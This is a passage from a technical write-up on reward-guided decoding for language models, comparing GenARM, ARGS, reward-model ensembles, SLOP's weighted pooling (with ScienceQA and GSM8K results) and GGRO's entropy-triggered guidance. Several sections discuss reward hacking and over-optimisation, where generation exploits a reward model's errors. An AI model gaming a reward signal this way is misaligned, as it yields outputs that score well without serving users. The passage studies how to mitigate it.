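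GenARM's token reward can fall indefinitely, so it needs a lower limit more than an upper one. In the earlier surname example, the wrong name ended up with a probability of 91% at λ = 1. If GenARM treated any reward-model probability below 5% as 5%, the wrong name's probability would fall to 17%. The limit would also weaken the reward model's ability to block harmful words, and nobody seems to have tested such a limit.

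### Combining several reward models

An answer that scores well because of one reward model's mistake may not score well with another, so an ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and takes the average, or the lowest score for extra caution. In 2023, Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles help against over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

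A calculation in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) helps explain why some over-optimisation remains. Suppose each reward model scores a correct answer higher than a wrong one by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. One model then picks the correct answer 84% of the time. Four models together pick it 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would not exceed 92%. Reward models trained on similar preference data will probably share many errors.

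Wang and colleagues' method, SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool), gives each model its own weight and also adjusts the base model:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^α · e^(λ₁ r₁(x, y) + λ₂ r₂(x, y) + …)

At α = 1 this is the usual tilted distribution with several rewards. A higher α sharpens the base model's distribution, like a lower temperature, and a lower α flattens it. To find the weights, SLOP samples answers to a set of calibration questions, scores them with every model, and adjusts all the weights together to raise the expected true reward. It can give a reward model a negative weight if higher scores from that model tend to go with lower true reward.

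Wang and colleagues first tested SLOP on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures, using 200 calibration questions with known answers. They paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could control. LLaVA alone was right 63.4% of the time, so following only the reward model would give worse results once its accuracy fell below that. When they ruled out negative weights, SLOP reduced the reward model's influence as its accuracy fell, and performance returned to roughly LLaVA's own. When the reward model's accuracy was below about 40%, which is close to guessing, allowing negative weights improved the results again.

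In the second experiment, four small language models scored answers to GSM8K problems by the probability each model assigned to them. One model wrote up to 200 answers to each problem, and SLOP chose among them. The table shows accuracy on the 1,119 problems outside the calibration set, averaged over different numbers of samples. The SLOP column is for the version that always picks the answer with the highest combined score.

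| Model writing the answers | One sample | Equal weights | Best-of-N with the best scorer | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibrated weights scored several points higher than equal weights when any of the three weaker models generated the answers, but much of the improvement came from using a stronger model to select answers. When Gemma generated them, Phi-3.5 had a weight of 33.9, more than three times that of any other model. When Phi-3.5 generated them, SLOP was no better than best-of-N. These tests checked answers against known solutions, so the gains don't depend on a reward model's scores. Calibrating the weights for a chatbot would be harder, because people or an AI judge would have to provide the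 true rewards.

SLOP's formula closely resembles GenARM's rule for several preferences but adds the setting α, so GenARM could adopt it without running another model. Doing so could also counteract the unwanted sharpening caused by using a plain log-probability as the reward. If the reward model were an untrained copy of the base model, α = 0 and λ = 1 would restore the base model's probabilities. However, weights that work for choosing among complete answers may not work token by token, and testing new ones would require generating new answers. ARGS could average several reward models' scores at each step, but using three models of equal size would triple the computation needed for scoring.

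### Guiding only where the base model is uncertain

Lin and Zhang reduce the number of places where the reward model can interfere. Their method, GGRO (Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization), rests on evidence that language models go wrong more often where they are unsure of the next token. It works as follows:

1. The base model writes normally while GGRO tracks the entropy of the next-token probabilities.
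2. When the entropy passes a threshold, GGRO uses the reward model's gradient to estimate how replacing the current token with each other token would change the reward.
3. It inserts the most promising token, called a nudging token, and lets the base model continue until the next uncertain point.
4. It repeats this several times for the same segment and keeps the version that the reward model scores highest.

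The formula in the paper has a minus sign, presumably by mistake, that would favour tokens with a lower reward. The gradient gives an estimate for the whole vocabulary at once, whereas ARGS scores each candidate separately. It also lets GGRO insert a token that the base model would hardly ever choose. Using the gradient requires access to the reward model's internal calculations, so a scoring service that returns only a number isn't enough.

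Lin and Zhang report that GGRO resists reward hacking better than methods that rely on heavy sampling, with little extra computation. Their experiments used ARGS only as a baseline, so they don't show whether selective guidance would improve ARGS.

A method that intervenes at fewer tokens can still depart further from the base model. Inserting a token with a base probability of 5% adds 3 nats to the departure, so ten such tokens add 30, whereas the small shifts at all 128 tokens in the earlier ARGS example added only 6.4 in total. GGRO also picks the highest-scoring version of each segment. This is a small best-of-N search, so it can exploit the reward model's errors in the same way.

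The entropy threshold would be easy to add to ARGS or GenARM, since both already compute the base model's next-token probabilities. Below the threshold, tokens would be chosen using the base model's probabilities alone, so the reward model would be needed at fewer steps. In the surname example, the base model assigns 98% probability to the correct name, so guidance would stay off and λ would have no effect on the name. The rule would also leave the base model's confident mistakes uncorrected, including harmful replies.
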